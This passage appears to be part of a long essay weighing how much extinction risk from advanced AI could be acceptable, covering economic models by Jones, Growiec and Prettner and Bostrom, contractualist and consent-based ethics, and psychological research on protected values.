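This is because consumption can then add only a limited amount to the value of life. In the example with a coefficient of 2, life today already has six-sevenths of the value that unlimited consumption would give it, so even infinite wealth overnight would justify at most a 1-in-7 risk. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

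Jones also considers AI that lowers ordinary mortality, such as by curing diseases. According to Bostrom, this greatly increases the total risk the planner accepts. In the model, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI halved everyone's yearly chance of dying and did nothing else, life expectancy would double, and a planner who did not discount the future could accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 50%.

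Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension*, adds to Jones's model the possibility that the planner can make AI safer by waiting. According to a correction from August 2025, the original code missed the best solution in some cases, and with the new code, a pause is worthwhile in those cases.

### Where the 0.28% limit comes from

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a much lower limit. They imagine an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the most important decisions. If its goals match human welfare, the economy grows by 30% a year; otherwise, everyone dies immediately. They compare this with a future in which AI never takes over, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and there is no risk of extinction.

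Let *W*ₐ be total welfare if the takeover goes well and *W*₀ total welfare without a takeover, with death counting as zero. If *p* is the probability of extinction, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − *p*) × *W*ₐ > *W*₀, so *p* must be below 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of risk aversion of 1.5 and discount future welfare by 3% a year. On these assumptions the limit is 0.28%. (One passage in their paper gives 0.0028%, but this looks like a slip, since their table and discussion both give 0.28%.) The limit stays between 0.05% and 0.3% when they vary growth after the takeover from 5% to 40% and the discount rate from 0.2% to 5%.

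The highest tolerable risk depends heavily on the coefficient and on a less obvious assumption about how far current consumption exceeds subsistence. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence level at which life is worth no more than death. Their published limits fit their formula only if people now consume about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would then be one dollar a year.

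On that scale, life is already almost as good as consumption could ever make it, so growth can add very little. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in the example above. The last column of this table applies their formula with the value of six.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Published limit | Limit if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
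|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The 0.28% limit is therefore not a reliable guide to what economic reasoning implies. People who share Growiec and Prettner's view of risk aversion but value a year of life at a few years' consumption should arrive at a limit more than fifty times higher.

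Growiec and Prettner calculate that, because of discounting, the planner would also accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, welfare that far ahead counts for only 0.28% as much as welfare today, so certain extinction then is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of it now. Many people would reject this conclusion, and anyone who thinks future people matter as much as present ones would have to.

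Their results also show that a risk below the limit can still be far too high to leave alone. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were having no AI. But the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance. So a developer who could make a system safer at a reasonable cost cannot defend the remaining risk by saying it is below the limit.

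### Russian roulette or surgery?

Bostrom compares developing AI to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but the patient will soon die without it, and if it succeeds it adds many years of healthier life. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use, because someone healthy who plays Russian roulette risks death for nothing.

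In his model, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view and counts only the people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of people would then die each year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy when

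(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, so *p* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 67%.

On its assumptions, this model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Bostrom has since told critics that it is not meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

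Refusing AI, like refusing surgery, would not keep anyone alive for ever. But the surgery comparison involves one patient, and humanity does not have a fatal disease in the same sense. The species could continue for a very long time even though individuals grow old and die. The operation also endangers only the patient, who can agree to it or refuse.

### How waiting changes the limit

The 97% limit applies only if the choice is now or never. If safety research is making progress, people can launch later at a lower risk, but some of those now alive will die before then, at a rate of about 2.5% a year in Bostrom's timing model.

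Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, *r* the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk, and *ρ* the rate at which people discount future years of life. Bostrom's condition for the best launch date then implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*).

The initial risk does not appear in this formula. It affects how long people have to wait, but not the level of risk at which they should launch.

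| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch at, with no discounting | Launch at, with 3% discounting | Launch at, with no discounting and only 20 extra years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 24% |
| 5% | 32% | 23% | 11% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Without discounting, for example, people should wait a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, but launch immediately if it starts below 19%. In the earlier example based on Binder's model, which counted only humanity's survival, a risk that started at 10% and fell at about the same rate justified waiting 23 years, until it was about 1%. The recommendations differ because Bostrom also counts ordinary deaths against waiting, and they are far more common than extinctions.

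Very fast and very slow progress both shorten the best delay. If the risk falls quickly, it is soon low enough to justify launching, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is fairly slow.

Discounting usually favours caution, because most of the extra years of life are far in the future. A 3% discount rate lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to about 44%. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

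Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even with a small bonus for playing. He models this by counting each extra year for less than the one before, with a coefficient of 0.26, which he calls typical of the health-economics literature. This lowers the acceptable risk only slightly, since 1,400 years of life is still worth about 14 times as much as 40. People who think the longer life could be at most twice as good should not accept a risk above 50%, even if waiting is not an option.

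Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests during the pause keep finding problems, the launch should come later. This advice works only if developers can pause. Bostrom says that any developer's lead is only a few months, and a competitor could catch up before the most useful tests were finished.

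### What the life-expectancy model leaves out

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only existing people, and mostly their wellbeing rather than their preferences. He finds the focus on existing people especially strange for Bostrom, who did much to make philosophers take future generations seriously. Häggström also worries that policymakers will treat the results as recommendations, whatever disclaimers the paper contains. Other critics say that choosing a person-affecting view largely settles the answer in advance. Bostrom defends the approach by saying that ethics is complicated, and that working out what one part of it implies is useful even to someone who does not accept that part as the whole truth.

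This defence is partly right. A calculation about existing people is informative because their lives matter on almost any moral view. But it cannot give the highest acceptable risk of *extinction*, because it leaves out what many people think makes extinction worse than other disasters.

Critics also point out that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing, perhaps with the help of less powerful AI. Bostrom accepts that this could justify a much longer wait. If other advances doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, and safety research reduced the AI risk by 10% a year, then without discounting people should wait until the risk was about 10% instead of 19%. The argument for accepting a high risk therefore also gives some support to spending more on medicine.

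The model also omits the possibility of a failed launch that is worse than death. An AI system, or a small group of people who controlled one, might keep everyone else alive in permanent servitude. If that seemed at all likely, it would lower every limit in the model, because the worst result would be many years of misery rather than zero years of life.

Some critics argue that the model implies delaying forever. If it implies a three-year wait today, they say, it will imply another three-year wait next year, when some of the people it counts will be new. This would be a serious fault if the risk stayed the same. But when safety research is making progress, the risk falls each year, while the level of risk at which the model supports launching stays the same, so the remaining delay gets shorter.

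### Is it worse if everyone dies at once?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone still dies. "Everyone" means different things in the two claims. Without superintelligence, the people now alive will die one by one over the next century or so, survived by their children and grandchildren. If AI causes extinction, they will die together, about 40 years earlier on average, and there will be no later generations.

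Suppose that each of the 8 billion people alive faces a separate 1% chance of death. About 80 million of them will almost certainly die, and humanity will continue. Now suppose instead that there is a single 1% chance that everyone dies. Each person's risk is the same, and so is the expected number of deaths. Someone who cares only about life expectancy has no reason to prefer one situation to the other.

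Some people would choose a 1% chance of extinction over the certain loss of 80 million lives, because it leaves a 99% chance that nobody dies. A reason to choose the certain loss is that humanity would survive it. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may reasonably accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because when individuals die, the survivors can still have children. They also cite an argument that evolution should favour more caution about a risk shared by everyone than about equally large risks that people face separately.

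The debate over Bostrom's paper includes a more forceful example. Suppose launching an AI system would certainly kill a random 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call this monstrous. Yet it gives each person the same life expectancy as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. The certain loss is also sure to leave 240 million survivors who can have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future has a reason to think the gamble is worse.

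Bostrom answers that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. He adds that some people object to the large inequality between those who die and those who live for centuries. The inequality does give egalitarians a reason to prefer the gamble. The appeal to killing is less convincing, because a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people would still seem monstrous if the deaths were an unwanted side effect, as they would be in the gamble.

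How much the end of humanity adds to the loss can be included in the calculation. Let *F* be the value of humanity's future after the people now alive, expressed as years of life for each living person. If this future would be equally good with or without AI, launching now is better than never launching when

(1 − *p*) × (1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*, so *p* must be below 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*).

If *F* is zero, the limit is 97% again. If people value humanity's future as much as their own 1,400 years, it is 49%. If 10¹⁶ future people count equally and each would live for a century, *F* is 125 million years and the limit is about 1 in 92,000.

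AI might also make the lives of future people longer or safer, which would raise the limit on tolerable risk. But future people could get the same benefits from a later, safer launch, so their interests mostly favour waiting. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.

*F* doesn't have to be zero on a person-affecting view either. Häggström points out that he is alive now and cares about future generations, as many other people do. Bostrom thinks people's concern for one another makes little difference overall, since grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to live longer, but this argument covers only people who already exist. Sceptics reply that falling birth rates and short-sighted politics show how little people care about the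 distant future. That may be evidence that *F* is small for most people, but people can care more about themselves and their families without being indifferent to the end of humanity.

### Aaronson's 2%

If continued AI development had less than a 2% chance of causing human extinction, Scott Aaronson would not consider that risk a good enough reason to stop. He defends this limit by pointing to other dangers that AI might remove. He calls the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", after the scholar in the German legend who makes a bargain with the devil. His own figure does not come from a model, and in Häggström's account he treats the parameter as a matter of individual judgement.

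A 2% risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths among people now alive, about as many as die from all causes in two and a half years. If AI would end most disease or prevent a catastrophe, that risk is easy to defend on a person-affecting view. It is much harder to defend if 10¹⁶ future people count, unless AI would also reduce the other risks to humanity by at least two percentage points.

Aaronson's limit also applies to AI development as a whole. If companies released 35 models with equal and independent risks, the limit would allow each model at most a 0.06% chance of causing extinction. Häggström declines to give a Faust parameter of his own, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk from AI, which he thinks is at least 10%.

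The limits in the table below are answers to different questions, so averaging them would be meaningless. The limits that assume a choice between launching now and never launching are too high if people could wait for a safer system.

| Method | What counts | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, for a technology that saves a million lives | Lives of people now alive | 1 in 8,000 |
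| Expected deaths, for the same technology | Lives of 10¹⁶ future people | 1 in 10 billion |
| Jones, with a coefficient of 1 | Consumption and survival | About 33% |
| The worked example of Jones's model, with a coefficient of 2 | Consumption and survival | 4.4% |
| Growiec and Prettner, with a coefficient of 1.5 | Consumption and survival, discounted by 3% a year | 0.28% |
| The same formula, with a year of life worth six years' consumption | Consumption and survival, discounted by 3% a year | 16% |
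| Bostrom, now or never, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years | Years of life of people now alive | 97% |
| Bostrom, now or never, with 20 extra years | Years of life of people now alive | 33% |
| Bostrom, with waiting, if the risk falls by 10% a year | Years of life of people now alive | 19% |
| Bostrom's now-or-never model, extended to future people | Years of life of present people and 10¹⁶ future people | 1 in 92,000 |
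| Aaronson | Personal judgement about AI and other dangers | 2% |

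## Can some people accept the risk on behalf of everyone?

Suppose a stranger slips a drug into a healthy woman's coffee. It has a 1% chance of killing her and otherwise adds ten years to her life. If she has 40 years left, she loses 0.4 years on average and gains 9.9, so it is an excellent gamble. She could still complain, even if the drug worked, because it was her life and the stranger didn't ask. Most of the limits on acceptable risk discussed so far, including the 97% from Bostrom's life-expectancy model, don't account for this complaint, because they depend only on the gains and losses and not on whether anyone agreed to the risk.

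Totals and averages also don't show who gains. An AI system might add trillions of dollars to the world economy while a subsistence farmer in a poor country got nothing, but if the system caused human extinction, the farmer would die as well as the shareholders.

### Rights against risk

One explanation of the woman's complaint is that the stranger violated her rights. Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), recognized that risk is a problem for such a theory. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, traces the problem through later work by Dennis McKerlie, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Shelly Kagan. If every risk of harm violates a right, nobody may drive a car or light a gas stove, since either could kill a neighbour. If only actual harm violates a right, a company that takes a 50% chance of causing extinction has wronged nobody if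 extinction doesn't happen. If only some risks violate rights, there has to be a cutoff, which Kagan thought would be arbitrary. These are much the same options that Huemer gave to people who rank survival above everything else.

A rights theorist might allow people to take risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. This works fairly well for drivers, who carry insurance. But nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after an extinction, so someone who relies on compensation to justify ordinary risks has a reason to be stricter about extinction risks.

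Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Driving roughly meets this test, because most people both impose the risk and benefit from the roads. Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson never explains what makes a risk "part of" such a system.

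However one explains the principle, AI development fits it badly. A few companies expose everyone to the risk, and almost nobody can expose them in return. Giving everyone the same permission would make things worse, because the risks would add up. Developers could try to meet the other part of the test by ensuring the medicines and the money reached everyone. That would answer the farmer's complaint about getting nothing, but the farmer could still object to not having been asked.

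### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, a theory that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is permissible if it is allowed by some principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as the burden it would place on them, and the complaints of different people can't be added together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Ann's complaint is stronger than any other person's, so we should save her even if a billion people get headaches.

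Contractualism is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him. From the *ex post* perspective, looking back after his death, Bob has a stronger complaint against allowing cars than anyone has against banning them. From the *ex ante* perspective, looking ahead, he faced a tiny risk in return for large benefits, so it would have been unreasonable to object.

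The philosopher Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* perspective with a case that Rüger describes. In it, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise recovers fully | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
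| 3 | A thousand children, known in advance, die and the rest recover fully | Certain death | Death |

Someone who judges by outcomes must choose the first vaccine, because with either of the others some child will almost certainly die. Frick chooses the second because he asks what would be best for one child considered alone. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to that child and the second 9.99. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, the doctors can tell each of them that they chose what was best for that child on the evidence they had.

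Rüger rejects this argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will disfigure the people in them and lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save that person. But if the boxes are painted so that nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected wellbeing is slightly higher if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (9.62 against 9.52), so on Frick's view you should let him do that. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make a killing permissible. He thinks contractualists should repair the *ex post* view instead.

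A fourth vaccine has a 99.9% chance of curing every child and a 0.1% chance of killing them all. Each child's prospects are the same as with the second vaccine, so Frick's test does not distinguish between them. If we judge by outcomes instead, the result depends on how much weight we give an unlikely outcome. If the worst possible complaint counts in full, the fourth vaccine is forbidden, and so is every act that might cause extinction. That is the absolutist view, but the same rule would forbid driving down a nearly empty road. If the complaint counts in proportion to the chance that anyone will have it, the fourth vaccine comes out far better than the second because it will probably kill nobody, even though it is the only one that could kill all the children.

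In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a middle view that judges outcomes but counts the risks people have to live under as well as the harms they suffer. People who lived for years under a serious threat of extinction could then complain even if it never happened. This would add to the case against the fourth vaccine, but no more than it adds to the case against the second, because each child lives under the same risk.

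### When one person needs the risk

Refusing to add up complaints can also favour taking enormous risks. In a case by Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred workers are in a field with an unexploded mine. Only one other person can disarm it, and he will certainly get pneumonia if he does. If he doesn't, one worker will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Beforehand, each worker has only a 1% chance of being the victim, so each has a complaint one-tenth as strong as his complaint about getting pneumonia, and he may apparently leave the mine alone.

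Suppose a patient will die this year unless a new AI system finds a cure, and launching the system has a 1% chance of causing extinction. The patient faces certain death, while everyone else faces a 1% risk of death. If only the strongest individual complaint counts, the company should launch, even though this means 80 million expected deaths to save one person. That result is much more reckless than the one we would get by counting expected deaths.

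Contractualists can reply that people may have reasons to reject a principle beyond its effects on their own wellbeing. People may object more strongly to being endangered than to not being rescued. But they sometimes accept danger for the sake of a rescue. In Frances Kamm's example, a city lets its ambulances speed when this will save five patients for every pedestrian killed, which many people think is permissible. Anyone might need an ambulance one day, and the risk to each pedestrian is tiny. A contractualist who wants to allow the ambulances and forbid the launch therefore again needs a limit on how large the risk to other people may be.

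Some people bear a risk without benefiting from the activity that creates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern technology and lives under a flight path. Debris from an aeroplane kills him. Even before the accident, Jeb faced a risk of death from flying and got no benefit in return, so he seems entitled to reject any principle that allows it. One answer is that Jeb does benefit from a more general principle, under which people may live as they choose even if this imposes small risks on others. He relies on that freedom for his own way of life.

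This answer is fairly convincing for aeroplanes. It is weaker for a technology that might kill everyone, because extinction would end Jeb's way of life along with all the others. He could reasonably accept a general freedom to impose small risks but reject a freedom to impose that one. A great many people may be in Jeb's position, including those who would refuse the benefits of advanced AI and those who would never receive them.

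### Who could object to extinction itself?

Contractualism also has an awkward view of what is wrong with extinction. In 2017 the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She argued that contractualists can accept only the last two, because people who are never born have no complaint and nobody has a complaint about the loss of rational life and civilisation in itself.

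On this account, a 1% chance of extinction wrongs people mainly by exposing each of them to a 1% chance of death. Apart from the distress of knowing that humanity might end, it is therefore no worse than 8 billion people each facing a separate 1% risk of death. The account also implies that future people could object to a power plant that poisoned them but not to one that prevented them from being born, a gap that Jonas avoided by arguing from the value of humanity.

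Critics of Finneron-Burns reply that nothing in contractualism rules out a claim to be brought into existence. But if possible people had such claims, couples who decided against having children would have to justify that decision to the children they could have had. Parfit suggested letting living people object on impartial grounds, such as concern for the wellbeing of future people. This would let contractualism take the future into account, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it might make contractualism converge with rule consequentialism, which judges rules by their overall results.

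### The veto

Contractualism is about what people could reasonably reject, so a developer could in principle apply it without speaking to anyone. Doctors, however, need their patients' actual consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this requirement gives a single non-expert a veto. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends.

Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that attempts to extend informed consent to engineering and planning have failed. Häggström presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If every affected person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. But anything weaker than a veto leaves people without the right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it should not be called informed consent. Even if 99.9999% of humanity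 agreed to a project, about 8,000 people would still refuse.

The closest comparison Häggström finds is geoengineering, which the philosopher Wong has discussed in connection with informed consent. A country that sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would change the weather for everyone, and nobody could opt out by moving. The comparison is good with respect to consent, but geoengineering is meant to reduce a danger people already face, so its defenders can more easily argue that refusing is also unsafe. Developers can argue this only if their systems would lower the total risk.

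Defenders of AI may object that a veto is one-sided, since people who die for lack of a cure never consented to the delay. But consent in medicine is also one-sided. Patients can refuse an operation, but they can't require a surgeon to perform one, especially one that endangers other patients. Deaths during a delay are still a reason not to wait, but they don't show that anyone consented to the risk.

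### Asking the voters

Häggström thinks AI companies need the population's collective consent, given through democratic institutions, before they proceed. Part of his reason is unrelated to extinction. Even if the companies succeed in their plans, they are likely to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and doing that without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Writing in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

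Democracies already impose risks on people who voted against them, such as those from motorways and nuclear power stations. A majority that voted to risk extinction would be risking its own members' lives too, so it would have a reason to be careful that a company choosing for strangers may lack. But the minority would have a say and no veto, so the vote would not satisfy someone who believes that each person has a right not to be exposed to the risk. It would also not satisfy Jonas, who held that no generation owns humanity and so none can vote to gamble with it. Few people would think a vote could justify a 50% risk of extinction for the sake of cheaper goods. Democratic authorisation is more plausible as an additional requirement on developers than as a substitute for an acceptable level of risk.

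Voters also probably could not be well informed when the experts disagree so much. Voters told that the risk is 0.38% would be voting on a very different gamble from voters told that it is 20%.

Even a well-run national vote would leave out most of the people affected. Many of the leading AI companies are American, but Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and they can't consent for anyone in India or Nigeria. An agreement among governments would include more people, though some governments don't represent their citizens. It would also bring back Hansson's dilemma, with countries in place of individuals. If every country has a veto, one refusal stops the project. If a majority of countries can decide, the others bear a risk they rejected.

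Future people can't vote. If 10¹⁶ of them had a vote each, everyone now alive would make up less than a millionth of the electorate. Scanlon suggested that trustees might speak for animals in moral argument, and a trustee might likewise speak for later generations. Such a trustee would probably ask for a long delay. How much this objection should weigh against the votes of living people depends on the old question of whether possible people count.

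Living people would disagree too, often for good reasons. Suppose a successful AI system would add 20 years to everyone's life, and it must be launched now or never. Someone with five years left would increase her life expectancy by accepting any risk below 80%, while someone with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25%. A person with a fatal illness might accept almost any risk, but might refuse if she had young children.

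People in identical circumstances may also feel differently about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone deciding for another person should use that person's attitude to risk, whereas Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious on someone else's behalf than they would be themselves. A launch exposes the bold and the cautious to the same chance of extinction, so no one can follow Buchak's rule for each of them separately. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) makes the related objection that some people could reasonably reject the limits on risk that contractualists propose, and suggests an adjustment based on the population's average. If this meant averaging the highest risks people would accept, a few bold people could raise the average a lot. If nine people would each accept 1% and a tenth would accept 91%, the average is 10%, which is ten times what nine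 of them would accept.

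## Do people refuse to trade human survival for other benefits?

Some people would say that no benefit could justify any chance of extinction, so we can't assume that everyone has a highest acceptable risk to include in an average. Psychologists have studied similar refusals to make trade-offs involving forests, endangered species and human organs. They call a value "protected" if the person who holds it says that nobody may trade it for any amount of another good.

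In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that these refusals come from rules about actions. People who hold a protected value care about taking part in a forbidden trade, not only about its results. To find out who holds one, researchers describe an act, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and ask whether large enough benefits would make it acceptable. Anyone who says no benefit would be enough has a protected value for fish species.

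Baron and Spranca expected people who refuse to trade to have several other attitudes, and each was correlated with refusing across the five experiments in *Protected Values*. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) illustrates two of them. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also think they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if refusing would not save a single tree. The other attitudes are a sense of moral obligation, anger at the thought of making the trade, and a tendency to deny that anyone needs to make it.

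People with protected values are less willing than others to destroy one forest to stop the destruction of several. Absolutists about extinction reason similarly when they forbid a state to sabotage its rival's dangerous experiment, even though the sabotage would lower everyone's risk. Some people would destroy a forest to prevent an economic loss but not to produce an economic gain, which resembles the exception Jonas made for averting a great evil. Baron and Leshner warn that it is easy to describe a gain as preventing a loss. For example, a company could say that a medicine adds years of life or that it prevents deaths.

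### Anger at weighing the options

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied values that a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to compare with ordinary goods, which they call sacred values. They distinguish taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money, from tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

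In one experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, 228 people read about a hospital director who could save a five-year-old boy with a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, another child needed the only available liver. Some participants read that the director found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it hard and thought for a long time. The researchers combined participants' judgements of his decision into a moral outrage score from 1 to 7.

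In the taboo version, outrage averaged 5.4 if Robert kept the money for the hospital and 2.5 if he saved Johnny. Even when he saved Johnny, participants were angrier if he hesitated first (about 3.4) than if he decided quickly (1.5). In the tragic version, they were less angry if he had thought for a long time (3.2 against 4.4).

Perhaps the participants disliked anyone who weighed a child's life against money. But they also had a sensible reason to rate Robert lower, because a director who struggles to decide whether a child's life is worth $1 million might decide differently next time. People would probably react similarly to researchers who calculate how much economic growth would justify a 1% chance of extinction, even if the researchers conclude that no amount would. That reaction would not show that the calculations were wrong.

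What people find taboo also depends on their politics. In another experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged routine purchases, such as a house, and taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Outrage averaged 4.5 for the taboo purchases and 2.7 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo purchases, while socialists minded the routine ones more than any other group. There were only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, but their disagreement suggests that a strong feeling that something is beyond price is weak evidence that it is. Human survival was not on the list, and the students might all have agreed about it.

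Refusals can also weaken when someone describes the trade differently. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Robert could say, for example, that the $1 million would pay for other children's treatment. Defenders of AI do something similar when they talk about patients who will die without new medicines instead of economic growth. The new description can be accurate, since money does buy medical treatment. It is misleading only if the money would go elsewhere, or if the patients could get their medicines without the risk.

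*Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about this research, reports that 90% of the people surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoptions. They objected mainly that the rich would get the organs and babies, that poor people would sell them out of desperation, and that there might be other solutions. Tetlock then asked whether they would still object if the poor had vouchers, everyone had a high guaranteed income and every other method had failed. About 60% still did. On these figures, only about a third of the opponents changed their minds when their stated reasons no longer applied, though the post gives no sample size. The others may have had a reason they could not put into words, or they may not have believed the assumptions.

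### Thinking of an exception

Baron and Leshner tested whether people who say that no benefit could justify a certain harm change their minds when they have to look for exceptions. For example, someone who says this about cutting down a rainforest may not have considered a cure for cancer.

An interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 acts, including building a dam that threatens many fish with extinction and exposing steelworkers to dangerous chemicals. The students ruled out 57% of the acts whatever the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would justify the acts they had ruled out. They could about half the time, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals.

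In one online experiment with 46 participants, the share of acts they ruled out fell only from 57% to 54%, which could easily be chance. In a second, with 63 participants, some people had to look for exceptions for half of the acts on a list. Their refusals fell from 48% to 34% for those acts and hardly changed for the rest. So looking for an exception can change people's minds about a particular act, but they do not seem to conclude that their other refusals might have exceptions too.

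When the 63 participants found exceptions to their own refusals, 20 of the exceptions were like-for-like trades, such as lives for lives or species for species. Only nine involved giving up the protected value for something else. Earlier questions about like-for-like trades may have given participants the idea. For extinction, the like-for-like exception is accepting a small chance of it to avert a larger one, as the engineers do when they deflect the asteroid. People who allow this exception have given up the absolutist view, but they can still give survival lexical priority over wealth and health. To show that they don't, a researcher would have to find that they accept some chance of extinction for the sake of those other goods.

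### When the harm becomes unlikely

Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out that people with a protected value seem to act as if it had infinite utility, since no competing benefit is enough to make them give it up. If such people multiplied values by probabilities, as Schell did with extinction, they would also have to refuse a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it.

Baron and Leshner asked 49 people, most of them students, to imagine being officials who decide whether to approve a new genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches in one eater per million to the extinction of several wild species. Participants rated each combination of harm and benefit at different probabilities. They also said whether they would accept the wheat if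 the probability of harm was low enough, or only if there was no harm. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of the harm | Approval by people who would accept some harm | Approval by people who had said "only if there is no harm" or "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

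People who had ruled out any harm still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the harm was very unlikely. Some of them may have meant only that the harm must not happen, which is consistent with approving a tiny risk. Baron and Leshner used clearer wording in their next experiment, in which 52 people judged ten kinds of harm, such as the extinction of an animal species or the decay of an important painting. This time, people counted as having protected values if they said that a policy was acceptable only if there was no chance of harm, or that nobody could be certain enough of its safety to allow it. These people still accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance of the harm more than half the time.

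Participants with protected values may have treated very small probabilities as zero, like someone who follows a de minimis rule. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they were also less willing to accept 125 instances of a harm than one, although people with protected values often say that the amount makes no difference. They accepted 36% of the risks when they judged them before answering the questions about their values and 18% when they judged them afterwards, perhaps because stating a principle made them want to stick to it.

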